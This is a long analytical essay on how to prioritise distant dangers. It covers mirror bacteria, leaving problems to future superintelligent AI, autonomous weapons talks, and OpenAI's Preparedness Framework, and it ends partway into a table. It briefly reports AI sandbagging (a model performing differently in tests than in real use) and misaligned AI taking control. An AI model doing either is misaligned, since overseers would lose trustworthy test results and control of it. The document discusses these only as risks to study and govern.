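Spending figures need the same care. According to Congressional Research Service (2025), the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants in 2019, totaling nearly $4 million, "to design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". A funder who added up spending on "mirror life" that year might have concluded that the danger was getting some attention, when the funded work was mainly bringing it closer. The totals are also incomplete, because Congressional Research Service analysts could not verify what the European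 Union and China had spent, and public budgets leave out private work.

Neither count includes the work other people will do later without prompting. Suppose two dangers are each 12 years away and ten people now work on each. One field stays the same size while the other doubles every two years.

| Invented figures | Steady field | Growing field |
|---|---|---|
| People today | 10 | 10 |
| People in year 12 | 10 | 640 |
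| Person-years of work over the 12 years | 120 | about 1,800 |
| Person-years in the first four years | 40 | 87 |

The two fields have the same number of people today, but the growing one will receive about 15 times as much work. If each doubling of the work does about the same good, an extra person-year in the growing field does about one-fifteenth as much good as in the other.

That comparison treats work as equally useful whenever it happens, but about half of the growing field's work happens in the last two years. If the defence has a lead time of eight years, somebody has to choose and design it by year four. By then the growing field has done only about twice as much work as the steady one. An assessor should count only the work that will come early enough to be used. By that measure, a fast-growing field can be nearly as neglected as it first appeared.

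It also matters why the field will grow, because growth that depends on an early piece of work is a reason to do that work. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), scientists had informally discussed the risks of mirror life for decades, but nobody assessed them thoroughly until building it began to look possible. Then 38 scientists published an assessment in December 2024, and official bodies responded to it. Someone in 2023 could have correctly predicted that governments would soon take an interest and mistakenly concluded that the assessment was unnecessary.

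### When neglect is a bad sign

A field may be empty because capable people looked at it and found nothing useful to do. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that useful work exists. If it does, others would probably have found it, so there is only a 20% chance that the field would still be empty. If it doesn't, the chance of an empty field is 90%. Finding the field empty should then lower the assessor's estimate from 50% to 18%. But if nobody has ever looked, the field would be empty either way, and the estimate should stay at 50%.

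It helps to find out who has looked into a technology's dangers and why they stopped. People have looked into atomically precise manufacturing, and it remains unclear what work would help. Nobody had looked into mirror bacteria, for reasons that had very little to do with whether an assessment would be worthwhile. A proper one needed immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and synthetic biologists, who rarely work together. Some of the people best placed to notice the problem also hoped to build mirror bacteria. Adamala and Glass, in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, recall that they started working on a mirror cell around 2018.

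### Tucker's framework

When a technology does not exist yet, a direct estimate of how tractable the problem is is likely to be a guess. Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, offered a more structured approach in *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), a book he edited on technologies that people can use for good or harm.

Tucker began with the risk of misuse, which the analyst rates as high, medium or low on four criteria. Accessibility is how easily someone could get hold of the technology. Ease of misuse is how much skill they would need. The analyst then considers the magnitude of the potential harm, and its imminence, meaning how soon a malicious person or state could exploit the technology. If the overall risk is low, there is no urgent need for new rules. If it is medium or high, the analyst goes on to ask how governable the technology is,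 using five more criteria:

- Embodiment, or physical form. Officials can license and inspect equipment and materials, whereas information is easy to copy.
- Maturity, meaning how far the technology has got between basic research and wide commercial use. A mature technology has many users who will resist limits or find ways round them.
- Convergence, meaning how many fields the technology combines. Each field has its own funders, journals and habits, so no single authority can reach all of them.
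- Rate of advance. Rules written for a fast-moving technology go out of date.
- International diffusion, meaning how many countries have the technology. A national law does less when researchers elsewhere can continue.

The answers help a government choose between binding law, softer measures such as guidelines and industry standards, and informal ones such as professional codes and training.

Tractability depends on more than whether a technology can be governed. No one can govern a natural pandemic, but masks and vaccines still help against it. An assessor therefore also needs to ask how well defences would work, and for mirror bacteria the prospects are unusually poor.

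### The warning of December 2024

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a policy article in Science, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that immune systems and natural predators, which recognise other organisms partly by the shape of their molecules, might largely fail to deal with such a bacterium. They could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

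Most of the 38 authors had initially doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks, and some had a long-term goal of creating them. Their change of mind is better evidence than the same warning from lifelong opponents of genetic engineering would be, because it went against their own research interests. Their judgement still rests on reasoning from known biology. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse note how speculative the language of the accompanying 300-page technical report is.

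Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to make mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. Two large gaps remained. Nobody could build an ordinary living bacterium entirely from non-living parts, and nobody could make the mirror versions of all the parts it would need. Progress on the first gap comes mostly from research on synthetic cells that has nothing to do with mirror life. This makes it harder to slow the development of mirror bacteria, because most of that research is useful and the group wanted it to continue.

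Their case for restraint before the capability exists rests on what would happen afterwards:

- Laboratories have accidents, even those with high containment.
- Engineered safeguards could fail through evolution or human error, and another group could repeat the work without them.
- Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.
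- The foreseeable benefits are limited, and there are other ways to get them.

They therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that the dangers are not extraordinary. They said funders should not support efforts to create them, and governments should prevent the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. The group wanted no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which may be useful for longer-lasting medicines.

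Tractability in this case depends heavily on when people act. Before the first organism exists, a fairly small number of funders and laboratories can prevent the harm by not taking on the difficult work of creating it. Afterwards, if the warning is right, even a very large effort would protect only some people and places. A funder who waited until the danger was certain would find the problem less neglected but much less tractable.

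### Two years of meetings and recommendations

The UK government's *Mirror life* summarises a January 2025 roundtable at which experts wanted regulators to distinguish mirror components, such as single proteins, from anything able to replicate itself. In February, nearly 100 people signed a statement after a meeting at Asilomar in California, according to Think Global Health. Its contributors knew of nobody still trying to make mirror bacteria.

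The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a conference in June. The institute reported that Margaret Buckingham, who chairs its ethics committee, concluded that "research to create mirror life should not be pursued". Scientists and policymakers met again in Manchester that September, as Gizmodo reported in *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of ‘Mirror Life’* (2025).

Later that month, the US National Academies held a two-day workshop at the request of a non-profit that some of the Science authors advise. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record much less agreement. One participant said that significant evidence for judging the threat was missing and that views varied. Another thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. Andrew Ellington suggested that creating a mirror ribosome, the machine that would make mirror proteins, might be a red line, while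 Joel Schneider said large technical hurdles might remain even after that. These were individual views, which the Academies did not endorse. The Academies also published a consensus study on the wider field of synthetic cells, *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), with support from the National Science Foundation, which had paid for the mirror-cell grants in 2019.

International bodies mostly sided with the original authors. In its March 2026 brief *Mirror Life*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of mirror molecules low but those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". It recommended a global forum to define red lines well before the technology is feasible. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary global moratorium, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by scientists at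 the National University of Singapore. The university co-hosted another meeting in September 2026.

The most concrete step so far is a footnote in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026. It places the creation of mirror organisms in a category of research that federal agencies may not fund. The policy doesn't forbid private work, but an institution that takes federal money for life sciences must report any research in the category that it does with other funds. The government is also exploring further measures for privately funded research. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

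After these responses, one more general warning about mirror bacteria would add little. Fewer people seem to be working on the remaining gaps, which include rules for private laboratories, ways for countries to check on one another, and experiments on how immune systems react to mirror molecules. A topic can be crowded while the most useful tasks within it are still neglected, so an assessor should, where possible, count the people working on each task.

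### Has AI shortened the decade?

WHO and the UN board both repeated "at least a decade" in early 2026, more than a year after the Science article, apparently without making new estimates. The original figure should therefore be counted from December 2024, which puts the earliest likely date at about the end of 2034.

*The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years. It quotes Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the 38 authors, on why the range is hard to narrow: "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?" He thinks mirror life is probably quite some way off. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters about the likely routes and bottlenecks, which could eventually provide an estimate from outside this group of scientists.

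Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that a model far more capable than any then available might discover much sooner how to create mirror life, and might help someone do it. He gives no figure, but the speed-up formula used earlier for nanotechnology can provide a rough one. Suppose AI of this kind arrives in five years and makes some share of the remaining work ten times faster.

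| Time needed at today's pace | AI speeds up 50% of the remaining work | AI speeds up 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.8 years | 6.4 years |
| 20 years | 13.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 40 years | 24.3 years | 14.8 years |

A treaty or law that takes eight years to put in place would come too late in both cases in the top row and only just in time in one case in the second. If the work would take 40 years at today's pace, there is time to wait even with a large speed-up. So the choice between the two shares matters less here than the uncertainty about how hard the biology is.

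*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives a reason to expect the lower share. It says AI may ease some of the technical hurdles, but current biological models have hardly any data on mirror systems to learn from. The lack of data is less of a limit for work on ordinary synthetic cells. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a cell assembled from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Singapore scientists stress that the cell is neither mirror life nor alive in the usual sense. It does show progress on one of the two large gaps, although AI may have played no part in it.

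The Economist has proposed limits on funding and AI in research that leads directly to mirror organisms, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Учёные приблизились к созданию очень опасных искусственных организмов* (2026). The limits on AI would be harder to enforce. The American policy doesn't restrict purely computational research unless it involves a foreign organisation on a list of concern. In an analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the biological AI tools considered potentially dangerous were fully open source, so a developer can't withdraw them.

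### Objections to limits

Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China who works on mirror-image molecules, supports caution but doubts that anyone could make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future (Chemistry World, *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*). If he is right, scientists would lose almost nothing from a ban on making one, because nobody could do it anyway. His doubt is a stronger argument against limits on earlier steps, which would make scientists give up useful research to prevent something that may never be possible.

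Experts disagree about how much would likely be lost under those earlier limits. Adamala and colleagues say that chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. But British government advisers point out that chemists cannot yet make some promising ones at scale, and that the hope of doing so is a main reason to develop mirror organisms. WHO predicts that advances in chemical synthesis could provide enough. The loss from restraint will therefore be small if chemistry improves as expected, and larger if it doesn't. The UK government note suggests limiting the length of mirror DNA that laboratories may make, which would still allow the short strands that medical research mostly needs.

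The evidence for a ban is thin, and others object that it is too thin to justify one, but waiting will not necessarily improve it. The Singapore scientists acknowledge that some of the central fears, such as that mirror bacteria would outcompete natural ones, can't be confirmed without creating the organism. Experiments with harmless mirror molecules can settle smaller questions, including how strongly an immune system reacts to them. Sceptics who want better evidence should support those experiments, and so should supporters of the ban, because the results could show that it is unnecessary.

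GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering, reports that several scientists called the warning about mirror organisms a dangerous distraction from experiments that make existing viruses more dangerous and could cause a pandemic now. That would be a good argument if the two problems competed for the same few officials, but in the United States the same policy ended up covering both, with the rules for mirror organisms in one footnote.

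### Scoring the case

The table gives one reasonable set of ratings for late 2026, using Tucker's criteria.

| Criterion | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Low | Nobody can make a mirror bacterium |
| Ease of misuse | Low | It would take rare skills and large investments |
| Magnitude of harm | Extreme, if the warning is right | Possibly global and irreversible |
| Imminence | Low | Probably not before about 2034 |
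| Embodiment | Mixed | Specialised materials, but published knowledge |
| Maturity | Early, which helps | No product or industry depends on it |
| Convergence | High, which hinders | Draws on chemistry, synthetic biology and perhaps AI |
| Rate of advance | Uneven | Components are advancing, but hard steps remain |
| International diffusion | Wide, which hinders | Several countries have the relevant skills |

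Three of the four risk ratings are low, but when the worst outcome is extreme, an analyst should go on to governability even if everything else scores low. A low rating for accessibility does not cancel an extreme one for harm. An analyst who averaged the ratings might call the overall risk low or medium, and under the framework a low result would wrongly lead to no further action.

The imminence rating is also misleading by itself. Many treaties take eight years or more to put in place, so a danger eight years away is less distant than it sounds. It is more useful to compare the time left with the time the slowest necessary measure would take. Tucker's criteria also concern misuse, but a mirror bacterium could do the same damage if a well-meaning laboratory lost control of it.

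The accessibility and ease ratings could also change abruptly after one group succeeded, because others would then know that it was possible and might learn how. The UN board expects further progress to make the work cheaper and simpler, so a wider range of people might try. Assessors should therefore rate these criteria twice, once for the present and once for just after a first success.

The governability ratings are mixed, but the technology's immaturity probably matters most, because it makes the Collingridge dilemma mild. The hardest part of a prohibition is deciding how early in the research it should apply. The Singapore scientists report no consensus on this, because the enabling research also produces the benefits. They suggest increasing scrutiny as research gets closer to a self-replicating organism.

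In a RAND study, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) are less confident in an approach that tightens over time. They say there are few reliable early warning signs and that defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They recommend pursuing legislation, treaties and international engagement in parallel now, because all three are slow. They also want the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are developing it, and to avoid statements that could start a race.

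On balance, these ratings support work now. Prohibiting the organism itself has little downside and suits the technology's early stage. The case for restricting its precursors is weaker and depends on the precursor, so the most valuable extra work is probably finding out where a limit would prevent the most danger while hindering the least research.

### Is Asilomar a fair precedent?

Supporters of restraint often point to the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and those that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Other recombinant work could continue, though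 the letter urged caution about adding animal DNA to bacteria.

The voluntary pause lasted about seven months, and scientists seem to have kept to it. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments and a few still ruled out. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as experience made the dangers seem smaller than many had feared. By 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. ORF Middle East credits the conference with influencing the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

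Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will stop specific experiments for a short time when respected colleagues ask them to. It is weaker evidence that they would accept the restraint Adamala and colleagues want, which has no end date. Biologists in 1974 expected to resume within months, and containment gave them a way to do so. Adamala and colleagues argue that no containment is good enough for mirror bacteria. But the 1974 pause interrupted experiments that scientists could already do and badly wanted to do, whereas very few scientists would have to give up anything if mirror bacteria were never made.

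The later relaxation of the rules is only one case, so it doesn't show that such fears are usually exaggerated. Scientists learned that most recombinant bacteria were safe by making them under containment and watching what happened. They can't safely test mirror bacteria the same way, because if mirror bacteria are as dangerous as feared, the experiment could cause the catastrophe.

Asilomar also dealt with accidents and left deliberate misuse off the agenda. At the time, the Soviet Union was building a secret weapons programme that later used the new genetic techniques, and the academics' voluntary agreement did nothing to stop it. A lasting ban on mirror life would have to include governments that distrust one another, so Kalra and colleagues want the United States to begin by working with the other scientific powers, especially China.

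## Leaving a problem to later, more capable AI

Work on a distant danger consists largely of research, planning and negotiation, and far more capable AI might do much of it faster and better than people can now. Deferral means leaving a problem for people to solve later with the help of such AI. It is a serious alternative to acting now on a technology like atomically precise manufacturing, because it requires no resources today and frees people for more immediate work.

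### The argument at its strongest

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe an argument for leaving some dangers to later AI in their paper for Forethought, although they reject much of it. The argument covers dangers that would arrive only after superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. If the superintelligence were aligned, meaning that it reliably did what people intended, it could work out how to regulate nanofactories, for example, probably better than any plan written in the 2020s. If it were misaligned, it would take control, and people's plans for regulating them would not matter. On this argument, early work is wasted either way, so people should concentrate on aligning AI and leave the other dangers until afterwards.

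MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that waiting for more capable AI is right for some work, such as drug discovery. If AI will soon make the search for new drugs dramatically faster, paying more chemists to search by hand today has limited value. The chemists' discoveries would help only in the years before the AI arrives, after which the AI's results would far exceed theirs.

Those years still matter because the chemists' work would keep some patients alive through them. They also matter when a danger already exists. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, leaving the problem to an AI that is ten years away means accepting an 18% chance that the catastrophe happens first. Waiting adds little risk only if the hazard stays close to zero until the AI arrives, which may be true of nanofactories but isn't true of engineered pathogens.

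### When deferral fails

Leaving a problem to later AI fails most obviously when the danger comes before the help. AI well short of superintelligence could help somebody make a pathogen, or help a small group take over a country. Forethought points out that a more powerful AI might be unable to restore the balance after a takeover, because the people who took over would control it. This possibility is easy to overlook if AI is classed only as aligned or misaligned, since an AI can do exactly what its owners intend and still be a disaster for everyone else.

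People can sometimes delay a danger without solving the underlying problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, so that people can use superintelligence to decide how to govern space before anyone settles it. A ban on making mirror bacteria could work similarly, since it would have to hold only until there were much better defences or good evidence that the organisms were harmless.

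Deferral also fails when the chance to act ends before more capable AI arrives. Forethought expected governments to make important new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last major space treaty has barely changed in nearly 60 years. Forethought also gives the example of the law on autonomous weapons, which governments are discussing now and which could affect how many drones they build later.

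Treaties and institutions also take years to set up, and superintelligence might not speed this up much, because governments would still have to consult, meet and vote. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules required 15 days' public notice. More intelligence in the laboratory would not have shortened that notice period. People also need time to learn, and elections and appointments decide years ahead who will be in charge when the AI arrives.

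Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with power, because the winner would have no reason to sign. For example, the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it builds superintelligence first. Both might prefer this to gambling on winning the race, because most people would rather have a fifth of a vast fortune for certain than a one-in-five chance of all of it.

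An agreement to split the prize equally works only if both sides are unsure enough of winning. Suppose a government considers half the prize 70% as valuable as the whole. It will accept an equal split only if it thinks its chance of winning is below 70%, so two governments that are each 75% confident would both refuse. The winner would also need a reason to keep its word, and Forethought concedes that making such promises credible is very challenging.

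Work today can change when AI help becomes available, what kind of help it is and who gets it. Researchers could collect data that lets developers train a useful system sooner, and governments could remove rules that stop officials from using the best models. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use publicly available models. Developers could also decide now whether an AI adviser should flatter politicians or challenge them.

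This last condition needs some care with dangerous technologies. Data linking a virus's genes to the disease it causes could help an attacker as well as a defender, so getting that help earlier might also bring the danger closer. Giving more people access to superintelligence has the same drawback, and Forethought would withhold dangerous knowledge such as how to design biological weapons.

### Help that arrives in time

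A danger that comes after superintelligence can still come before the defence. Let A be the year in which sufficiently capable and trustworthy AI arrives, L the number of years the defence would then take with its help, and D the year in which the danger arrives. Deferral works only if

$$A + L \le D$$

More capable AI would shorten L, but it would also speed up research on the weapon and so bring D closer. The outcome depends on whether it speeds up the defence or the weapon more, and a defence that includes laws, training and construction may gain less than a weapon that depends mostly on design.

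The speed-up formula used earlier for nanotechnology shows how much this matters. Suppose AI makes 80% of the remaining work on the weapon ten times faster, but only half of the work on the defence. A defence that would take eight years without AI then takes 8 × (0.5 + 0.05) = 4.4 years.

| Invented figures: work left on the weapon when the AI arrives, at today's pace | Weapon ready after | Defence ready after, if all the work waited for AI | Defence ready after, if people had already done the slow half |
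|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 0.4 years |
| 20 years | 5.6 years | 4.4 years | 0.4 years |
| 30 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 0.4 years |

Deferring all the work fails in the top row, leaves little margin in the middle row and is reasonably safe in the bottom row. If people do the slow half in advance and leave only the fast half to AI, the defence is ready in time in every row. A funder can therefore start some of the work now and defer the rest. Negotiating, training officials and setting up an inspectorate are good candidates for an early start, while technical analysis can often wait.

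The last column assumes that the slow work can begin before anyone knows what the weapon looks like. That is plausible for training officials, but much less so for building a factory to make protective equipment, because the builders would need the design first.

### Where Forethought draws the line

Applying their conditions, MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or techniques for shaping what people want, both of which they expect to come late in the technology explosion. They still want a few people to develop expertise in them, because these technologies could affect other problems. They think people should prepare today for highly destructive technologies, AI takeover and concentration of power, which could arrive before superintelligence can help.

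Atomically precise manufacturing, however, is on both lists. The same paper describes it as a highly destructive technology, next to new biological weapons, drone swarms and huge nuclear arsenals. Forethought's summary also groups nanotechnology with bioweapons and drone swarms. Presumably MacAskill and Moorhouse mean that only some destructive technologies will arrive early. That is reasonable, but it means a funder can't rely on the category and has to estimate an arrival date for each technology.

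The paper gives no evidence for the late date. As a rough check, Snodin's figures give a 1–2% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040 without transformative AI coming first, and a 3.2% chance that it arrives by then after transformative AI. If the technology does arrive by 2040, these figures imply about a one-in-three chance that it arrives before transformative AI, which would be too early for deferral to work.

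More recent AI forecasts make Forethought's order more likely. If the chance of transformative AI by 2040 is 50% rather than Snodin's 16%, the 3.2% becomes 10%. With 1.5% for the other path, the chance of the wrong order falls to about 13%. It may be even lower, because early AI leaves fewer years in which nanotechnology could come first. But AI could be transformative before it is superintelligent, so nanotechnology might arrive in between, when AI can speed up the chemistry but can't yet handle the consequences.

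If atomically precise manufacturing arrived before the AI expected to manage it, the result could be serious harm. Forethought says the technology could produce the other weapons on its list, including mirror bacteria. Keeping a few experts on the subject, which Snodin also recommended, is an inexpensive precaution.

### Criticism from two directions

Some readers object that the paper assumes people will solve the hardest problem, which is aligning or controlling a superintelligence. Nobody has shown that this can be done, and these critics think a takeover is by far the most likely result of building one, so they see preparing for other dangers as a distraction. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 90% should indeed care less about other preparations, because they would matter in only 10% of futures, compared with 99% for someone who puts the chance at 1%. That makes the preparations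 about a tenth as valuable, but they could still be worthwhile in a field where almost nobody works.

The critics want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. If governments succeeded, AI below that level could still help people make pathogens and drones, but the superintelligence that deferral relies on to solve these problems would never be built. Anyone who supports such a ban therefore has more reason to work on the physical dangers now.

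Others object that superintelligence may take much longer than Forethought expects, while existing kinds of AI make the same dangers worse in the meantime. This also counts against deferral. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 2%, the chance that it happens before help arrives is 18% over a ten-year wait and 45% over a 30-year wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that an intelligence explosion might not happen this century, but reply that much of the preparation would waste little even if it turned out to be unnecessary.

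### Drone swarms and autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without human intervention. Autonomy matters for drone swarms because one pilot can steer only one drone, or perhaps a few. Forethought calculates that ten billion drones the size of a large beetle, more than one for every person alive, would take up about 160,000 cubic metres and so fit inside one large aircraft hangar. The calculation shows that a country could hide such a force, but it leaves out range, batteries and how each drone would find its target, so it doesn't show that the force would work. Forethought also says that swarms are currently much cheaper to build and operate than to defend against.

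Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and laser weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At the 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States and others opposed binding limits, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Members sent the subject back to a group of government experts. The Swiss delegation, also speaking for Germany, warned that technical progress could overtake the discussions.

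The expert group later received a mandate to work out elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. It adopted a report in September 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls that report heavily watered down. He followed the talks closely, but he writes as a campaigner who wants a treaty and works for Lex International, a philanthropic fund.

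The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil and six other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia held up the first day by objecting to observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that the Red Cross wanted negotiators to finish in one year, while the United States proposed five years.

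A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, Løvold says, but the wording grew weaker during the week. The protocol became "an instrument", which might not be binding. At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

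Participants in the UN talks on autonomous weapons gave themselves two years. The experts may recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier.

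Accounts differ somewhat on which countries stood in the way. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian's reporting, adds Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey to the countries that preferred a non-binding text. But it also describes European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, as supporting a new protocol or being open to one. Some governments may have disliked a binding protocol but been willing to accept one. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a compromise.

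### Has the chance already gone?

Armies began using AI in weapons and targeting before diplomats had agreed on rules for it. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports concern about weapons with autonomous functions and varying amounts of human oversight in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. According to Antena 3, Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran.

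These reports mix targeting systems with fully autonomous weapons, which a treaty would probably treat differently. A targeting system can propose a target for a person to approve, whereas a fully autonomous weapon needs no approval. Stern reported that experts in 2021 assumed people still made the final decision on the battlefield. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, now says that armies have tested or deployed weapons that attack without human intervention, including in Ukraine. As a campaign, it has an interest in defining such weapons as broadly as possible. The evidence that militaries rely on AI to choose targets is much clearer than the evidence that they often let weapons attack entirely on their own.

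This growing reliance supports Forethought's view that the opportunity is passing. A military that has bought autonomous weapons and trained its soldiers to use them has more to lose from a ban, which is the entrenchment Collingridge described. Løvold compares the present to the start of the nuclear age and warns that rules could become much harder to set as the technology spreads.

But Russia and the United States also opposed binding rules in 2021, before much of this had happened. Perhaps they would never have agreed to such rules, in which case campaigners have lost less by the delay than they think, and another two years of the same diplomacy may achieve little. The talks are also some evidence against the idea that states will agree to limits while they don't know who will gain the advantage. Nobody knows which country will have the best drones in 2040, yet several leading military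 powers would rather avoid limits on themselves than impose them on their rivals.

### Would rules made now bind later drone forces?

In 1995 members of the same convention set an encouraging precedent by banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had put them into general use. That protocol came into force in 1998, nearly three years after adoption. If states adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028 and it took as long, it would come into force in late 2031. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, while drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, so states would be much more tempted to ignore a ban.

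Supporters could also negotiate elsewhere, without the consensus rule. States banned cluster munitions that way in 2008, and according to Stern's report, the same approach largely worked for landmines because the willing countries put pressure on the others. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Such a treaty could be much stricter than anything the Geneva process is likely to produce, but it would not bind the countries most able to build enormous drone forces. Their smaller neighbours might join, but they could withdraw when they felt threatened.

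The rules' content matters as much as their legal form. The rules under discussion concern how a weapon chooses its targets, so a country could obey them while owning any number of drones. They would restrain a swarm only if they required a separate human decision for each attack. If 1,000 operators each needed one minute to approve an attack, they could approve 60,000 an hour. A million attacks would then take almost 17 hours, which would give the other side time to respond and leaders time to stop. If one officer may approve the whole swarm at once, the rule hardly limits it. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the conference's chair expects the new mandate to help settle which weapons to ban and which to permit under regulation, so negotiators still have a chance to address this problem.

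Even a well-worded treaty would be hard to enforce. A drone that waits for approval may differ from one that doesn't only in its software, which its owner could change in an afternoon. An inspector can count missiles, but would learn little from the outside of a drone. A country with highly automated factories might also build a large force within months of leaving the treaty, so the other members would have little time to react.

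More capable AI could make a treaty easier to verify. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries might one day build a treaty's limits into their automated forces in a way that each could check. That would be a good reason to leave some of the technical work on inspection until later, but not to postpone the agreement itself, because a country that already has the stronger drone force may see no reason to accept limits, however easy they are to verify.

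## Written criteria and triggers for acting

An institution that decides a danger deserves work can lose its commitment when staff leave, budgets shrink or a rival pulls ahead. It can guard against this by writing down in advance which dangers it will watch and what it will do if one comes closer. Diplomats have yet to agree on rules for autonomous weapons, but several AI companies have written rules for their own models, and events in 2026 tested some of those rules.

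### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns abilities of AI models that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An ability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates passes five tests:

1. Plausible. Someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI (the most capable models) to severe harm.
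2. Measurable. OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe. There is a believable account of how the harm would reach the size in the definition.
4. Net new. Without frontier AI, nobody could cause the same outcome with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. An old kind of harm can still pass if AI makes it larger, cheaper or possible for new people.
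5. Instantaneous or irremediable. People would feel the harm at once, or it would become inevitable because nothing feasible could put it right.

If a company compared each model only with the one before, each step might look small even if ten steps together added a great deal. The 2021 baseline prevents this.

OpenAI tracks three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has two thresholds. A "High" model would make existing routes to severe harm significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model would open a new kind of route to severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

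A Research Category covers an ability that could contribute to severe harm but doesn't pass all five tests. OpenAI promises to study how the harm might come about, work on ways to measure the ability, and publish summaries where feasible. The five Research Categories include nuclear and radiological weapons and "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than it would in real use. Only Tracked Categories have High and Critical thresholds that can hold up a release.

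None of the five tests covers when the danger will arrive, whereas Tucker's framework has a separate criterion for imminence. Measurability partly substitutes for this criterion, because testers can usually measure only dangers that are fairly close.

### Four technologies, five tests

OpenAI has classified biological and nuclear weapons but not drone swarms or atomically precise manufacturing, though the same tests can be applied to them. In the table, "OpenAI" marks the company's own verdicts, including those implied by the category it chose. The other verdicts come from applying its tests from outside the company, and OpenAI might disagree with them.

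| Test | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Drone swarms | Atomically precise manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
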